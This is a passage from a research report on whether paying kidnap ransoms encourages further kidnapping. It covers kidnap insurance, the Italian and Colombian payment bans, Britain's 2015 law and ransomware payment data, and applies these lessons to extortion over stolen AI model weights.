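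Since a large country has more citizens to kidnap, Loertscher and Milton also looked at changes over time. They reasoned that if jihadist groups had learned which governments pay, kidnappings of those countries' citizens should have risen faster than kidnappings of Westerners in general. They found little sign of this between 2010 and 2014. France had a reputation for paying, but kidnappings of French citizens did not clearly increase.

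Kidnappers often don't know whom they are taking. In June 2015 gunmen in Nigeria seized an Argentine agricultural engineer who later said the kidnappers had mistaken "South America" for "American". Others take whoever is nearby when they arrive. Beatrice Stockly, a Swiss missionary, had lived in Timbuktu for several years when she was kidnapped in April 2012, after jihadists and Tuareg rebels had begun capturing towns in northern Mali. Neither case shows any sign that the ransom policy of the victim's government mattered.

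*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a New America paper by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, similarly found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. They compiled 1,185 cases of Westerners taken by terrorists, militants or pirates between 2001 and 2016. Americans were the largest group, with 225, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

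Jenkins found a similar pattern over a longer period, with the most victims coming from the two countries that most firmly refuse to pay. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 American victims between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans.

The best evidence for deterrence in these counts concerns al-Qaeda. In an interview broadcast by WRVO (2014), the journalist Rukmini Callimachi said that al-Qaeda's immediate affiliates had taken 53 known hostages in five years, of whom fewer than 6%, or at most three people, were American. New America's longer list has almost the same share, eight Americans out of 130, although Americans made up 19% of all the Westerners in its data.

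Al-Qaeda's affiliates may have avoided Americans because Washington would not pay. But many of their kidnappings happened in former French colonies in and around the Sahara, where, as Jenkins points out, Europeans were easier to find. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart only if they knew how many people of each nationality were in each area, and Loertscher and Milton say such figures are largely unavailable.

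### Concessions and later kidnappings

In a 2016 study that Jenkins reviews in detail, Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler examined whether kidnappings increase after kidnappers get what they want. They used data from 1978 to 2013 on three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The last two groups overlap because most of the ten countries are also in the EU.

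Their statistical model estimates how the expected number of kidnappings in a month depends on kidnappers' earlier successes. They also use it to search for dates when the underlying rate changed, which helps separate the effect of a concession from that of, say, the start of a war.

| Hostages' nationality | Cases with a concession, 1978–2000 | Cases with a concession, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
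| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period from 1978, they estimate an increase of 26% to 57%.

The University of Texas at Dallas, where all three worked, announced a somewhat different result. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) reports that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not pay. The passages Jenkins quotes concern the effect of past concessions on later kidnappings. They don't mean that kidnappers take fewer Americans than Germans, and Sandler told Horner that Americans would be the main target "no matter what we do".

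### How both findings can be right

Brandt and colleagues mostly measured something different from the studies that found no link between ransom policy and nationality, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose country A refuses to pay and has 20,000 citizens in dangerous places, while country B pays and has 5,000. Kidnappers take one in 1,000 of A's citizens, or 20 people. B's payments have raised its citizens' risk by 80%, to 1.8 in 1,000, so kidnappers take nine of them. Comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that paying is safer.

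Payments by one country may also endanger citizens of other countries. If kidnappers seize any foreigner they find and check the passport later, a ransom from one country encourages them to take more foreigners of every nationality. A comparison of nationalities would then show no difference even if ransoms had made kidnapping much more common. Loertscher and Milton accept that ransoms may encourage groups to kidnap more, and say they did not set out to measure this.

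The studies disagree about whether refusing to pay protects the citizens of the country that refuses. Brandt and colleagues believe that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% increase in kidnappings by refusing to pay after 2001. New America found no evidence that Americans and Britons were safer from kidnapping than other Westerners. I find New America's position more convincing for kidnappings in war zones, because refusal can protect a country's citizens only if kidnappers know their nationality and care about it.

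All of these studies have small samples, so a single event can distort the results. The 356 American victims in the Global Terrorism Database average about eight a year, ranging from one to 19. In 2014 the Islamic State took 77 Turkish consulate workers and truck drivers, who make up 19% of all the jihadist groups' victims in Loertscher and Milton's data.

Hidden payments are harder to correct for. Brandt and colleagues recorded a concession in fewer than a quarter of cases involving the ten countries that reportedly pay. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain. Some of those hostages may have been freed without a ransom, but the gap suggests many payments never became public. Some famous refusals may also have been deals. In a popular story about four Soviet diplomats kidnapped in Beirut in 1985, Soviet agents frightened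 the kidnappers by cutting off a relative's ear. Soviet officials later told Jenkins that they had instead pressed Syria to stop fighting the group the kidnappers were acting for.

The missing payments could bias the estimate in either direction. If governments hide many ransoms, some cases that look like refusals ended in payment, and the true effect of concessions may be larger than it appears. But if journalists uncover ransoms mainly when kidnapping is already increasing, the effect will look too large.

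Concessions and kidnappings can also rise together when a group captures territory, because it finds more foreigners to kidnap and has safer places to hold them while it bargains. It will probably take more hostages and collect more ransoms, even if the ransoms did not cause the later kidnappings. Brandt and colleagues' model can allow for a sudden change of this kind, but a gradual one would be harder to separate from the effect of payment.

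The evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is moderately good, and it fits what happened in Brazil, in Argentina and during the arms sales to Iran. There is much less evidence that one country's refusal makes kidnappers leave its citizens alone.

### Why more American and British hostages died

The studies agree more closely about what happens after a kidnapping. Jihadist groups killed 47% of the American hostages in Loertscher and Milton's data, compared with 12% of other Westerners. New America counted 90 murdered Western hostages, of whom 41 were American and 14 British. Jihadist groups freed 25% of their American hostages and 33% of their British ones, compared with 81% of those from the rest of the EU.

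American policy may not be the only cause, since jihadist groups had other reasons to kill Americans. The United States was fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan, and later bombing the Islamic State in Syria, and Jenkins considers their hostility a major factor. In Loertscher and Milton's data, 73% of the killings happened within 30 days, so few can have followed long negotiations that broke down. However, kidnappers who already knew that the United States would not pay may have seen no point in waiting.

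Two unusual groups of hostages widen the gap. The Islamic State's predecessors killed seven members of the US military, whom they would probably have killed anyway. Excluding them lowers the share of American hostages killed from 18 of 38 (47%) to 11 of 31 (35%). The Islamic State released all 77 Turks, and excluding them raises the share of other hostages killed from 12% to about 15%. With both groups excluded, Americans were a little over twice as likely to be killed, instead of nearly four times.

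Hostility alone does not explain the rest very well. Al-Qaeda's North African branch called France its principal enemy, but jihadist groups released 69% of their French hostages. In Syria, the Islamic State held four Americans, all of whom died, and 16 continental Europeans, 14 of whom it released. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Kidnapping Ransoms and Sahel* cites the 2009 killing of Edwin Dyer, a British hostage, as an example of what can happen when kidnappers hold people from countries that pay together with people from countries that refuse.

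France's change of policy in 2010 allows a rough before-and-after comparison. After a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau that year, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data came after that raid. But at least five of the 12, including Germaneau, died during rescue attempts or in revenge for actual or threatened raids, so unpaid ransoms cannot explain all the deaths. France also continued to pay in some cases.

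Rescue is a dangerous alternative to paying a ransom. In New America's data, one in five attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists ended in the hostage's death. Pierre Korkie, a South African held in Yemen, died during an American raid in 2014, hours before his captors were due to free him for a ransom of $200,000.

Mertes and colleagues report that their studies from 2020 and 2021 found that concessions make a safe release more likely and reduce casualties. They also accept Brandt and colleagues' finding that concessions lead to more kidnappings. A government that pays may well save the current hostage but put other people in danger.

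### What ransoms pay for

Even if a ransom causes no further kidnapping, the group that receives it can spend it on other violence. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga of attacks in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. They compared attacks by JNIM and a rival group, ISGS, before and after ransom payments to JNIM. If both groups faced similar conditions but only JNIM's attacks increased, the ransom was a likely cause.

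After two payments to JNIM, the number or intensity of its attacks rose within 90 days. Lohse and Nyga warn that there were few cases and that JNIM may have had other new sources of money. They also measured attacks in general, so their study provides little evidence on whether the ransoms led to more kidnappings.

An earlier review by START, the research centre that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, found no settled answer about how concessions affect the number of attacks by violent extremist organisations (VEOs). In one model described in the review, *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (2012), the effect depends on how willing the group is to take risks.

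### Arrests and the break-up of gangs

Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and destroying their organisations reduced kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. His clearest example is the United States, where criminal gangs often kidnapped for ransom in the 1920s and 1930s. After the kidnapping and death of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son, Congress made it a federal crime to take a victim across state lines, and the FBI began to investigate such cases.

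The government let families pay ransoms, and the FBI used the negotiations to learn about the kidnappers. The arrest rate eventually approached 100%, and those convicted faced life in prison or execution. Professional criminals gave up kidnapping as too risky, and it became rare.

Families continued to pay, so q and R in the condition q·R + V > c could stay high, but near-certain punishment made c higher still. Suppose a kidnapper can collect $1 million and considers a long prison term as bad as losing $5 million. Even if every family pays, kidnapping stops being worthwhile once the chance of conviction exceeds 20%. Where kidnappers are rarely caught, deterrence would have to come almost entirely from refusing to pay.

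The effects of punishment and refusal are harder to separate in Germany. In 1975 the government released prisoners to free a kidnapped candidate for mayor of Berlin. A different group, the Red Army Faction, later kidnapped the head of the employers' association and demanded the release of four of its leaders, while its Palestinian allies hijacked an airliner. This time the government refused, and commandos rescued the passengers. Three of the four leaders killed themselves in prison, and the kidnappers murdered their hostage. There were no further kidnappings, which could be because the government had refused or because the group had lost its leaders.

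According to HSToday's *A 50 Year Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas*, embassy takeovers declined as the buildings were more heavily fortified and governments became less willing to meet demands. The decline strengthened the belief that refusing concessions had worked, though better protection also helped and may explain much of it.

Nobody has tested the effect of arrests with a statistical model like the one Brandt and colleagues used for concessions. Jenkins's evidence is a series of national histories in which governments usually changed several things at once. But the pattern appears in countries that paid, countries that refused and one where the government let private citizens decide, which makes it more convincing than any single case.

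### What applies to AI developers

The safe return of a hostage has no equivalent for stolen weights. Hostages held by jihadist groups had a 75% chance of a bad outcome if they were American and a 19% chance if they were citizens of EU countries other than Britain. Sandler estimates that each hostage freed through a concession leads to roughly one more kidnapping. If payment explains the whole difference in outcomes, and the second victim's government also pays, the two kidnappings produce an average of 0.38 bad outcomes, still fewer than the 0.75 from refusing once.

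The same amount of encouragement would make paying a mistake in the earlier example of stolen weights, where paying reduced total harm only if it caused fewer than one additional theft for every three payments. This comparison leaves out the violence that ransoms finance and any third or fourth attack. Including either would strengthen the case against paying.

The finding that kidnappers rarely choose victims by nationality probably applies to some attacks on AI companies but not others. TeamPCP, the group that tampered with the LiteLLM library, collected passwords from whoever installed the tampered version, so announcing that it never pays would hardly have protected a company. But someone who spends months and $1 million trying to steal one developer's weights has a strong reason to find out first whether that developer pays. A no-concessions policy could therefore deter extortionists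 from attempting such a theft, if they believe the policy and have no other use for the weights.

If the leading AI developers refused to pay, extortionists could turn to their data suppliers, cloud providers and customers, just as the guerrillas in Argentina turned from officials to executives. When Salesforce refused to pay, Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters already had 39 other companies to pursue. A refusal by developers would work better if the suppliers that hold their secrets also refused, or at least held fewer secrets.

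The American distinction between public and private payment may not work for a frontier model either. The US government can refuse to pay while a hostage's family quietly pays the ransom. RUSI's *The Policy Works Until it Gets Personal*, based on surveys in six countries in March 2020, suggests that other governments consider a similar approach. But extortionists who receive $25 million from an AI developer learn that the theft was profitable, whoever sent the money. To deter them by refusing to pay, a government would have to persuade developers to refuse as well.

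Arrests should deter both data thieves and kidnappers, because they make both crimes riskier. But police would need to catch a large share of the thieves, and kidnapping flourishes where police cannot catch enough kidnappers.

An attacker who controls a developer's agents is in some ways closer to a group occupying an embassy. The developer knows where the agents run and can cut off their access, much as police can surround a building. As with embassies, better protection may reduce such attacks even if the developer's policy on paying doesn't change.

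Kidnappers and data thieves face different pressures as time passes. A kidnapper has to feed, guard and hide a hostage, and Loertscher and Milton suggest that this burden may help explain why killings become more common again after a year. A thief can store weights for almost nothing, but the threat to release them weakens as openly published models catch up, whereas a hostage's life keeps its value to the family.

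The public would probably put less pressure on a developer to pay than on a government with a citizen held hostage, at least when a threat concerns only a company's secrets. In their first survey, of 301 Americans, Mertes and colleagues found moderate support for never conceding to terrorists, averaging 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Across three surveys with a total of 1,547 participants, telling people about the benefits of concessions made them more willing to concede. Those benefits are easy to see when a captive's family appears on television. Few voters would care as much about a stolen file, so a developer could keep a promise to refuse more easily than a government can, unless the file was likely to get people killed.

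## Kidnap insurance and laws against paying ransom

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms usually let employers and families pay. Many companies and aid organisations buy kidnap insurance, which reimburses ransoms and provides professional negotiators. Insurers lose money when ransoms rise or kidnappings become more common, so they try to hold both down. Italy and Colombia passed laws to stop families from paying, and Britain forbade insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists.

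### What a policy covers

According to *Pirates, kidnappings, and ransom* (Henk, 2013), kidnap insurance began after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's son in 1932 and by 2013 brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year in premiums. The business is secretive, but one insurer, the London P&I Club, publishes its terms for covering ships and their crews (*K&R Cover Policy Terms*, 2025).

Under these terms the shipowner pays the ransom, then claims the money back by showing that it paid under duress. The insurer also covers a ransom lost on its way to the kidnappers, the hostages' wages, and counselling for up to three years afterwards. Because reimbursement comes later, an owner that tells kidnappers it is short of cash may be telling the truth, and it may have to borrow to pay them. The policy covers the interest on such loans.

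The insurer retains a consultancy, S-RM, whose crisis team of 18 has handled more than 2,000 kidnappings, hijackings, extortion attempts and other crises. The consultants choose and train the person who talks to the kidnappers, write scripts for the calls and plan how to deliver the ransom.

The owner loses its cover if it breaks certain rules. It must keep the policy secret from everyone who doesn't need to know about it. It must tell the police, or let the consultants do so, as soon as the hostage's safety allows. Before it agrees to pay, a senior officer must approve the ransom, and the owner must make every reasonable effort to rule out a hoax. One such hoax took place during the hostage crisis in Lebanon in the 1980s. Two con artists who claimed to be in touch with the kidnappers had already obtained a down payment from the Church of England when Jenkins warned Anglican officials about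 them.

This policy would not cover an AI developer whose weights were stolen, because it excludes any loss caused by "malicious or non-malicious electronic data activity". The developer would need cyber insurance.

Employers often hide the insurance even from the staff it covers, because a hostage who doesn't know about a policy cannot reveal it. Anja Shortland, a political economist who wrote *Kidnap: Inside the Ransom Business*, explains that kidnappers make less money if hostages keep their employer out of the negotiations. *Held to ransom* (Shortland, 2019) adds that the family or a struggling subsidiary should negotiate where possible, because kidnappers expect less from a payer with little money.

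Secrecy matters most against kidnappers who research their victims. Former members of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, told Danielle Gilbert that they planned kidnappings carefully and chose some victims for ransom and others for political demands. Gilbert also recounts in *‘No Concessions’?* (2019) that some of a French journalist's captors wanted to release him, until others saw mass protests in France and decided he was worth a large ransom.

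### How a demand for $1 million became $99,814

Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) reprints Shortland's account of a Mexican case in which kidnappers demanded $1 million for a company owner and threatened to mutilate him. A consultant on the case knew that earlier kidnappings in the area had settled for around $100,000, and that the kidnappers there had not carried out such threats. The hostage's brother offered $40,000, then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the hostage's wife pawned her rings, which brought the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted.

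Smaller and smaller raises in the ransom offer show the kidnappers that the money is running out. In the following invented sequence, each raise after the first is half the previous one, so the total offer never exceeds $100,000.

| Offer | Raise | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $40,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $85,000 |
| 4 | $7,500 | $92,500 |
| 5 | $3,750 | $96,250 |
| 6 | $1,875 | $98,125 |

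If guarding and feeding the hostage costs the kidnappers $3,000 between offers, they gain nothing by waiting for the sixth offer. Negotiators call this wringing the towel dry. It works only if the family never offers more in response to a threat, because kidnappers who find that threats raise the offer will make worse threats. Relatives find this hard to accept, which is one reason to have an outsider negotiate.

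The settlement does not have to be money. When kidnappers in Yemen demanded $500,000 for an aid worker, a former British special forces officer negotiated with tribal elders for 36 days and got the hostage released in exchange for a village generator. In the Niger Delta, Shortland reports, pirates for many years returned hostages within a week for about $10,000. She considers it unethical to offer more for a faster release there, because news of a large ransom spreads and puts other people in danger.

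Consultants who keep ransoms low can become targets themselves. Felix Batista, who had negotiated many ransoms in Mexico, disappeared in the city of Saltillo after giving businessmen a seminar on avoiding abduction. In the foreword to Jenkins's paper, John Parachini of RAND writes that people saw Batista's disappearance as a warning not to resist the kidnapping rings.

### Why competing insurers hold the same line

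An insurer that overpays can harm its competitors. Suppose 20 insurers have equal shares of the market, and one of them could end a case early by paying an extra $200,000. Ending it early would save the insurer $400,000 in fees and other costs. But kidnappers would hear of the payment and demand more in later cases, costing the market $2 million. The insurer would bear only a twentieth of that, or $100,000, so it would gain $100,000 overall while the other 19 together lost $1.9 million.

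A single insurer that covered everybody would bear the whole $2 million, so it would refuse. The kidnap insurance market relies on shared rules instead. About 20 groups of insurers compete for customers, but all work within Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks. According to the extracts from Shortland's paper, every kidnap policy in the world is written or reinsured there. Members must follow the same rules on contracts and negotiations, and they exchange information about cases without identifying clients. Members who mislead the others or pass information to outsiders risk exclusion. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016) describes Lloyd's as a club that does part of the work of a government.

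When executives were kidnapped in Argentina in the 1970s, their companies bargained alone. According to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*, panicking firms agreed to huge ransoms, which led to a payment of $60 million for Jorge Born in 1975, worth about $275 million in recent money.

Insurers would rather prevent a kidnapping than negotiate over one. They put customers in touch with security consultants who know which hotels, drivers and roads are safe. They can also charge more for travel through dangerous areas, and the London P&I Club may add an area to its list while a policy is in force.

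Some of this protection amounts to paying armed groups in advance. Where the police are weak, a militia, clan or rebel movement may decide who gets kidnapped. Shortland explains that consultants arrange for such groups to benefit from a company's presence, for instance through a guard contract or a community project, and can threaten to withdraw several companies at once if the group breaks the agreement. This may well be cheaper and safer than paying ransoms, but the money still reaches people who might otherwise kidnap. When ransom payments fall, the armed groups' income therefore falls by less.

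### Whether insurance invites kidnapping

Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care over losses that somebody else will cover. An insured company might send staff to more dangerous places, or agree to a higher ransom because the insurer will reimburse it. Kidnappers who knew about the insurance would have a reason to look for insured victims. In the condition q·R + V > c, insurance could raise both the chance of payment, q, and the size of the ransom, R.

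*Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes* (Fink and Pingle, 2014) uses a mathematical model of a kidnapper and a family. In the model, a family that dislikes risk benefits from insurance, provided that buying it doesn't make kidnapping much more likely. If buying insurance doesn't affect the chance of a kidnapping, the family should insure against the whole ransom. Otherwise it should insure against only part, which limits what a kidnapper can hope to gain.

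Insurance may also save lives in the model, because it lets families ransom hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill. As an invented example, suppose kidnappers kill 10% of uninsured hostages and 2% of insured ones. Insurance then reduces deaths unless it makes kidnapping at least five times as common. If kidnappings rose from 100 to 300, deaths would fall from ten to six, but 200 more people would be kidnapped.

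Fink and Pingle assume that the kidnapper and the family both have complete knowledge, so the kidnapper knows about the insurance. Secrecy clauses are meant to keep kidnappers from finding out, so the model is a better guide to what happens when secrecy fails than to the market insurers try to maintain.

No public data can show how often it fails. Researchers would need to compare kidnappings of insured and uninsured people doing similar work in the same places, but insured employers must keep their policies secret. Even with a list of policyholders, the comparison would be difficult, because companies in the greatest danger have the most reason to buy insurance and may also spend the most on guards.

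Shortland's account relies heavily on cases and on access to people in the business, who have reasons to describe it as successful. Her cases support the claim that a patient negotiator can lower a ransom, but they are much weaker evidence about how many kidnappings would happen without insurance.

In *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, Shortland also compares insured cases with those that governments negotiate. She argues that governments have no obvious budget limit and often want a quick settlement, so terrorist ransoms reach millions of dollars and reliably lead to new kidnappings. But the two kinds of case differ in other ways too. A terrorist group may want publicity or the release of prisoners as well as money, so a consultant who offered it $40,000 might do no better than a diplomat.

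### Somali pirates and the cost of waiting

Somali piracy tested this system with much larger sums. Pirates seized ships worth millions of dollars, anchored them within sight of the coast and negotiated for months, sometimes years. King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026) describes Shortland's surprise at how little violence there was and how reliably the ships eventually sailed away. The World Bank and two partner organisations estimated in 2013 that pirates off the Horn of Africa had collected between $339 million and $413 million in ransoms since 2005, an average of about $2 million for each of the 179 ships they hijacked.

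Ransoms rose from hundreds of thousands of dollars in the early years to several million by 2010, even though London insurers and experienced negotiators were involved. One likely reason is that delay is expensive for a shipowner. If a tanker earns $30,000 a day, another 60 days of bargaining costs $1.8 million. An owner who expects those 60 days to lower the ransom by only $1 million will prefer to pay sooner, even though a high ransom makes the next hijacking more attractive. Insurance against lost income can make the owner more patient, but the insurer then bears the cost of the delay.

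Hijackings became rare after 2012. By then warships patrolled the area, many merchant ships carried armed guards, and crews had learned to make their ships harder to board. Ransoms were still profitable, but pirates could no longer capture many ships. This suggests that protecting ships did more to end the wave of hijackings than limiting ransom payments did.

### Italy's freeze on families' assets

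In 1991 Italy passed a law to prevent ransom payments. It required courts to freeze the property of a kidnapped person and their close relatives, and it banned ransom insurance. A judge could still allow a payment as part of a police operation.

Supporters of payment bans often cite Italy, where gangs kidnapped dozens of people a year for ransom in the late 1970s but only a handful a year by the mid-1990s. Most of that fall came before the 1991 law. The law also introduced protection and lighter sentences for criminals who testified against their associates, which made it easier to convict gang members of all kinds, so even a sharp fall right after it would not have shown that the freeze was responsible. Jenkins concludes that the Italian and Colombian bans had "little apparent effect".

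A freeze can also make kidnapping safer for the criminals, because it gives families who want to pay a reason not to call the police. Suppose that before the law, 80% of families pay a ransom of $500,000, so a kidnapper expects $400,000. The chance of conviction is 30%, and the kidnapper considers prison as bad as losing $1.2 million, so the expected cost of prison is $360,000. Ignoring other costs, the kidnapper's expected profit is $40,000.

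| | Expected ransom | Expected punishment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | $400,000 | $360,000 | $40,000 |
| After it, families still report | $250,000 | $360,000 | –$110,000 |
| After it, fewer families report | $250,000 | $180,000 | $70,000 |

In the second and third rows, the freeze reduces the share of families who pay to 50%. Kidnapping stops being profitable if families still report the crime, but becomes more profitable than before if their failure to report it halves the chance of conviction.

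*Ransom Kidnapping*, a 2019 survey of the economics of the crime, reports that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may have unintended effects on the number of hostages who die. A family that cannot access its money has less to offer a kidnapper who is prepared to kill.

### Colombia's ban and the Constitutional Court

Colombia went further in January 1993, when a new law made it a crime to pay a ransom or help arrange one. Negotiators there had already faced legal risks. Arish Turle, a founder of the consultancy Control Risks, spent months in a Colombian jail for helping to arrange a payment, according to Parachini's foreword to Jenkins's paper.

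That November, the Constitutional Court struck down the punishment for families. It reasoned that the state could not punish people for paying to save the life or freedom of someone it had failed to protect. Jenkins similarly argues that under bans in general, prosecuting a family would be difficult and many people would find it morally repugnant.

The ban on families therefore lasted less than a year, too short to learn much about its effects. Kidnapping increased through the rest of the decade, and in some years kidnappers took more than 2,000 people. Guerrilla groups were expanding at the time and got much of their income from ransoms. Kidnappings fell in the 2000s, when the armed forces drove the guerrillas out of many areas, even though families were still allowed to pay.

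Colombia's experience is better evidence of whether a ban can survive a court challenge than of whether it deters kidnapping. A court would find it easier to uphold a ban on paying for stolen trade secrets, because nobody's life depends on the payment. But a developer threatened with the release of a dangerous model could raise the Colombian families' objection on behalf of the people the model might harm.

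### What Britain prohibited in 2015

British insurers may sell kidnap policies and reimburse ransoms paid to ordinary criminals, and the London P&I Club was offering such cover under English law in August 2025. But under *Part III Terrorist Property* (2000), the part of the Terrorism Act that Parliament amended in 2015, an insurer commits an offence if it reimburses a ransom that it knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, somebody has paid or is going to pay to meet a demand made "wholly or partly for the purposes of terrorism". Jenkins's 2018 statement that Britain had recently prohibited the sale of kidnap insurance is therefore too broad.

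The government's reasoning resembled the moral hazard argument. The *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) warn that expecting reimbursement might make it easier for people to pay terrorists. However, British law already prohibited funding terrorism, including through arrangements that a person had reason to suspect would fund it. The new offence mainly removed doubt about whether the law covered insurers, so its effect was probably modest at most.

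Any effect on kidnapping would be hard to detect, because terrorist kidnappings could have fallen after 2015 for reasons unrelated to insurance. The Islamic State, which had held many of the best-known Western hostages, lost most of its territory in the following years, and fewer journalists and aid workers were travelling to the areas where it had kidnapped people.

The distinction between terrorists and criminals could matter to an AI developer. The official commentary in *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* (2015) refers to a definition of terrorism that includes threats designed to influence the government. That definition probably doesn't cover a gang's demand for $25 million for stolen weights, but it might cover a group's threat to release a dangerous model unless the government shuts down an AI company. Having cause to suspect terrorism would be enough to bar an insurer from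 reimbursing a payment.

### Bargaining over stolen weights

Kidnap negotiators depend on knowing the usual ransom. The consultant in Mexico could aim for $100,000 because other families had settled for about that much. Frontier weights have no usual ransom, since nobody has confirmed a theft of them from a frontier developer. The first public payment would set one, so if a developer paid $25 million, the next thief would have little reason to accept $2 million.

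A frontier developer also can't plausibly claim to be poor. The press reports its fundraising and valuation, and a thief who can reach the weights may also be able to read its accounts and insurance policy. Shortland says governments similarly struggle to convince kidnappers that they have run out of cash. The smaller and smaller increases in ransom offers that persuaded the Mexican kidnappers would look like a bargaining trick coming from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

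Bargaining slowly still has some value when weights are stolen, because the threat to release them weakens with time. When an agent is hijacked, it can be disastrous if customers suffer damage every hour. Delay then makes sense only if the attacker pauses the attack during the talks and the developer uses the time to cut off access.

There are only a few frontier AI developers, so they could agree on rules and share information more easily than the thousands of employers that buy kidnap insurance could. But they have nothing like Lloyd's power to exclude a member that breaks the rules, and they would be sharing details of their security failures with competitors. Suppliers such as Mercor would also have to join.

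Insurers have struggled to apply their kidnap methods even to ordinary ransomware. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which Shortland wrote with Tom Keatinge and Jamie MacColl, reports on a workshop of 25 specialists in kidnapping and ransomware. They agreed that the two crimes and their insurance markets were too different for ransomware negotiators to simply copy kidnap negotiators' methods. Extortion over stolen weights differs even more from kidnapping, because there have been no cases to learn from and a developer that pays gets nothing in return that it can check.

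Efforts against art theft may offer a more useful example, because they reduce what stolen goods are worth to anyone but the owner, instead of limiting the ransom. The Art Loss Register tells auction houses and dealers which works are stolen, which makes a famous painting hard to sell. Shortland credits the register with helping to shrink the market, but expects that the Louvre will never recover the jewels stolen from it in 2025, since thieves can melt down the metal. Companies that rent out computing hardware could similarly watch for stolen models. That would make the weights less valuable to criminals who need to rent machines, though they might disguise the model by altering it, and a state with its own data centres would not need to rent any.

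## Ransomware: who pays, who is insured and what payment buys

Kidnap insurers keep their records secret, but there is a lot of public data on ransomware. The security company GuidePoint reported that gangs listed 2,760 victims on their leak sites in the third quarter of 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

### From locked files to stolen files

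Many ransomware gangs now copy a victim's files without locking them. *Out of the Crypt*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reports that attackers locked files in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, compared with about 90% or more between 2021 and 2024. The insurer Resilience counted theft alone in 65% of incidents in the second half of 2025, while Google's figure for the year was about 15%. Each company sees different victims, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any of the percentages.

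Locking a large network takes computing power and often sets off alarms, whereas copying files can look like ordinary traffic. In one case Unit 42 describes, the intruders began copying data 39 seconds after getting in. Thieves can also use disclosure rules to hurry victims. European law, for example, gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. But paying rarely removes the duty to report, so a company that pays to avoid reporting usually gains nothing.

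Better backups have also made locking files less profitable. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, covers attacks on companies between 2019 and 2022, most reported to the Dutch police and the rest handled by a firm that helps victims recover. Only 11% of victims with fully working backups paid, compared with 58% of those whose backups had failed. Of those with no backups, 27% paid, perhaps because their data was less valuable.

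Backups don't protect against a leak, so one might expect victims of data theft to pay more often than victims whose files are only locked. Theft alone could be very profitable in 2021, when a gang called CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations through a flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% paid, earning the gang tens of millions of dollars. Knowledge of the flaw had reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars.

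CL0P did much worse in 2026, when it attacked users of Windchill, which manufacturers use to manage product designs. It had named about 71 victims by late September, and GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments. Most of the stolen material was engineering files and product specifications, which GuidePoint says put victims under less regulatory pressure than personal data does. ShinyHunters, which steals customer records, averaged about $600,000 per victim in the payments GuidePoint tracked in 2026.

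An AI developer's code and weights are more like engineering files, while its customers' conversations with a chatbot are personal data. A gang that broke into a developer might therefore earn more from the conversations, even if the weights had cost far more to produce. A model whose release would endanger the public is an exception, because the danger, rather than privacy law, would create the pressure to pay.

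### How many victims pay

Coveware, which Veeam owns, publishes the longest regular series on ransom payments. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest rate on record, down from 36% two years earlier. When attackers had only stolen data, 15% paid. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* put that rate at 19% in the third quarter of 2025.

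Coveware does not give a separate payment rate for cases with locked files, but it must be higher than the overall rate. If half of the cases in the second quarter involved theft alone, 23% of the other victims paid.

Both published payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment. The average payment fell from $1.88 million to $1.03 million, but the median rose from $150,000 to $400,000. A few large payments by law firms had raised the previous quarter's average, so neither change is strong evidence of a trend.

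Surveys find much higher payment rates. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims whose files had been locked paid. The survey covered 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries whose organisations had been attacked in the previous year. According to SC Media, Proofpoint, another security company, found that 54% of victims worldwide and 58% of those in Britain paid.

| Data | Whom it covers | Period | Share that paid |
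|---|---|---|---|
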